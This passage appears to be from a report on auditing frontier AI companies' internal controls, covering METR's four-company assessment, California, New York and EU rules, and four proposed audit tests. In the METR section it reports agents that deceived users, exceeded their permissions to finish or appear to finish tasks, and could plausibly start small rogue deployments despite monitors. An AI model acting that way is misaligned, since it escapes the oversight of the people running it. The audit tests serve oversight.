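An early review shows why this is worthwhile. METR (2026) examined what Anthropic wrote in February about the risk from automated research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had considered only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also recommended a larger sample and more precise answer options for the staff surveys Anthropic had relied on.

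About once a year, Anthropic will also pay a third party to check whether it followed its policy. But this review covers only procedure, so a company could pass even if its monitor caught nothing. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expected something more useful, namely independent audits that would test whether a sample of its security controls worked, along with attacks by expert testers.

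Certificates have a similar limit. Anthropic holds one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages AI. It shows that an accredited auditor found the required management processes in place, but it provides very little evidence about whether someone could steal the weights.

Judging the controls is hard partly because nobody has agreed on how to audit an AI company's security. The experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked developing audit protocols seventh in importance among the field's needs, and ranked specifications for the most demanding attack tests second in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests and audits. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias, and the need seems real even without the ranking.

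### METR's assessment of four companies

The most in-depth outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of AI development. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

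METR organized the evidence around whether the companies' agents had the means and motive to start a rogue deployment, and whether the companies' safeguards left them the opportunity.

On means, agents could complete some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent. On motive, they routinely deceived users or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. On opportunity, the companies' monitors had caught a lot of bad behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

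METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR thought the agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The word "plausibly" in this conclusion doesn't mean that METR found a rogue deployment. The reassuring half assumes that the company is already investigating or has decided to act, and reaching that point took weeks in OpenAI's July incident. METR also expected the agents' ability to sustain rogue deployments to increase substantially within months.

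METR acknowledges that any company could withdraw without the public learning about it, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company started and withdrew, and a company with a lot to hide could have avoided scrutiny this way. Each company could also redact or anonymize information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says these changes removed some interesting details that supported its main claims.

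METR needs the companies' goodwill to get access, and it acknowledges that this affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The report is therefore little help to a customer choosing between two of the four companies.

But the companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response to their comments. The exercise also covered each company's internal use as a whole, whereas most evaluations cover one model at its release. METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. The next round would be more convincing if companies had to announce their participation at the start, because outsiders could then see if one withdrew.

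### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. They must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit.

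A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A company that promises to revoke a departing employee's access within an hour and takes two has arguably broken the law, but the same delay probably wouldn't violate a promise of "appropriate" offboarding.

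New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version largely follows California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union goes further on paper. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, set a security goal that covers insiders as well as outside attackers, and normally have independent evaluators assess their riskiest models. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

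The Act is weakest on models that a company never releases, because its duties apply to models on the EU market. A lab could run a far more capable model internally for months before those duties clearly applied to that model.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce it in court. Amazon and Microsoft, which host many of these companies' models, did not sign.

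Anthropic also committed to embed independent evaluators in the company, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic intends to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support such evaluators, including who pays them, what they may see and how to protect their independence. The value of the pledges depends on those terms, because even evaluators with full access would help the company more than the public if they needed permission to publish.

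### Four tests

The best evidence that a control works is that someone competent recently tried to defeat it and failed. An outside auditor could run the following tests at any large AI company without seeing its trade secrets.

| Test | A pass | A result that shouldn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Planted unregistered instance | The launch fails, or the team finds the instance within its stated time, identifies the weights and the account that loaded them, and stops it for good | The team stops it, but it restarts overnight |
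| Planted leaver's credential | Every session, key and supplier login stops working within the stated limit, and a later attempt to use one raises an alert | The main login fails, but an API key still works |
| Timed shutdown | Every copy and every program it started stops within the stated time, counted from the alert, and all are still off a day later | The model stops answering, but programs it started are still running |
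| Restored log | The team recovers every planted event from the protected copy, with the right identity and time | The team recovers a readable file but can't tell what is missing |

For the **unregistered instance**, the auditor chooses the cluster, the hour and the number of chips. One or two senior people should know about the test so that they can call it off, but nobody else should. The instance should run an already released model with its safeguards on and no route to the internet, so that it does no harm if nobody finds it.

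One pass proves little, because a team that finds only half of such instances has an even chance of passing. That team would find ten out of ten only about once in 1,000 attempts. If a team finds 20 out of 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that it finds at least 86% of similar instances. This result applies only to instances like those tested, so the auditor should include some that are nearly idle, some that load only on demand, and some that run inside an approved project.

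A company can check its own offboarding with the **leaver's credential** test, a blind version of the test account. The personnel department processes an invented engineer's departure along with that week's real ones, and the auditor tries each of the engineer's credentials, including a login at an outside supplier, every few minutes. The staff who close accounts mustn't know which leaver is invented, or they will take more care than usual. Raising an alert about these attempts matters as much as blocking them, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a former employee's credentials.

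For the **timed shutdown**, the auditor needs to decide when timing starts. Companies tend to publish the fastest part of their response, as OpenAI did with its 35-second figure. In April 2026, Anthropic contained a security incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Contractors at its suppliers had obtained an API key through a flaw in a data platform and had been able to reach an unreleased model for about two weeks, so the 90 minutes were less than half a percent of the total time.

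The auditor should therefore raise a realistic alert at an inconvenient hour and record when someone reads it, when someone decides to act, when the model produces its last token and when the last program ends. The target should be a harmless model with several copies, including one in a different file format and one that restarts automatically. The auditor should then search for any remaining copies without using the team's list.

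Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a prototype the company has built to check whether an output came from a particular set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began attaching cryptographic signatures to all its internal model traffic and found one harmless fault. An auditor could use such a check to confirm which model was answering, but would first have to test that the check worked.

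The auditor begins the **restored log** test months in advance by planting 20 harmless events, such as a read of a dummy checkpoint or a request that should set off a filter, and keeping a private list of them. Later, the auditor gives the team one working day to restore all the records for those days from the write-once copy. Recovering only 19 of the 20 events counts as a failure until someone can explain the missing one, because it may come from a system that records nothing.

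This test would probably have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month gap within the first week if someone had sent a harmless request through the contractors' system each week and checked for the flag it should have produced.

A company should publish how many tests it ran, how many it failed and its slowest times. It can fix each fault before publishing, so the figures would be of little use to a thief. A company that reports passing 17 of 20 tests and explains the three failures deserves more trust than one that says only that its controls are robust.
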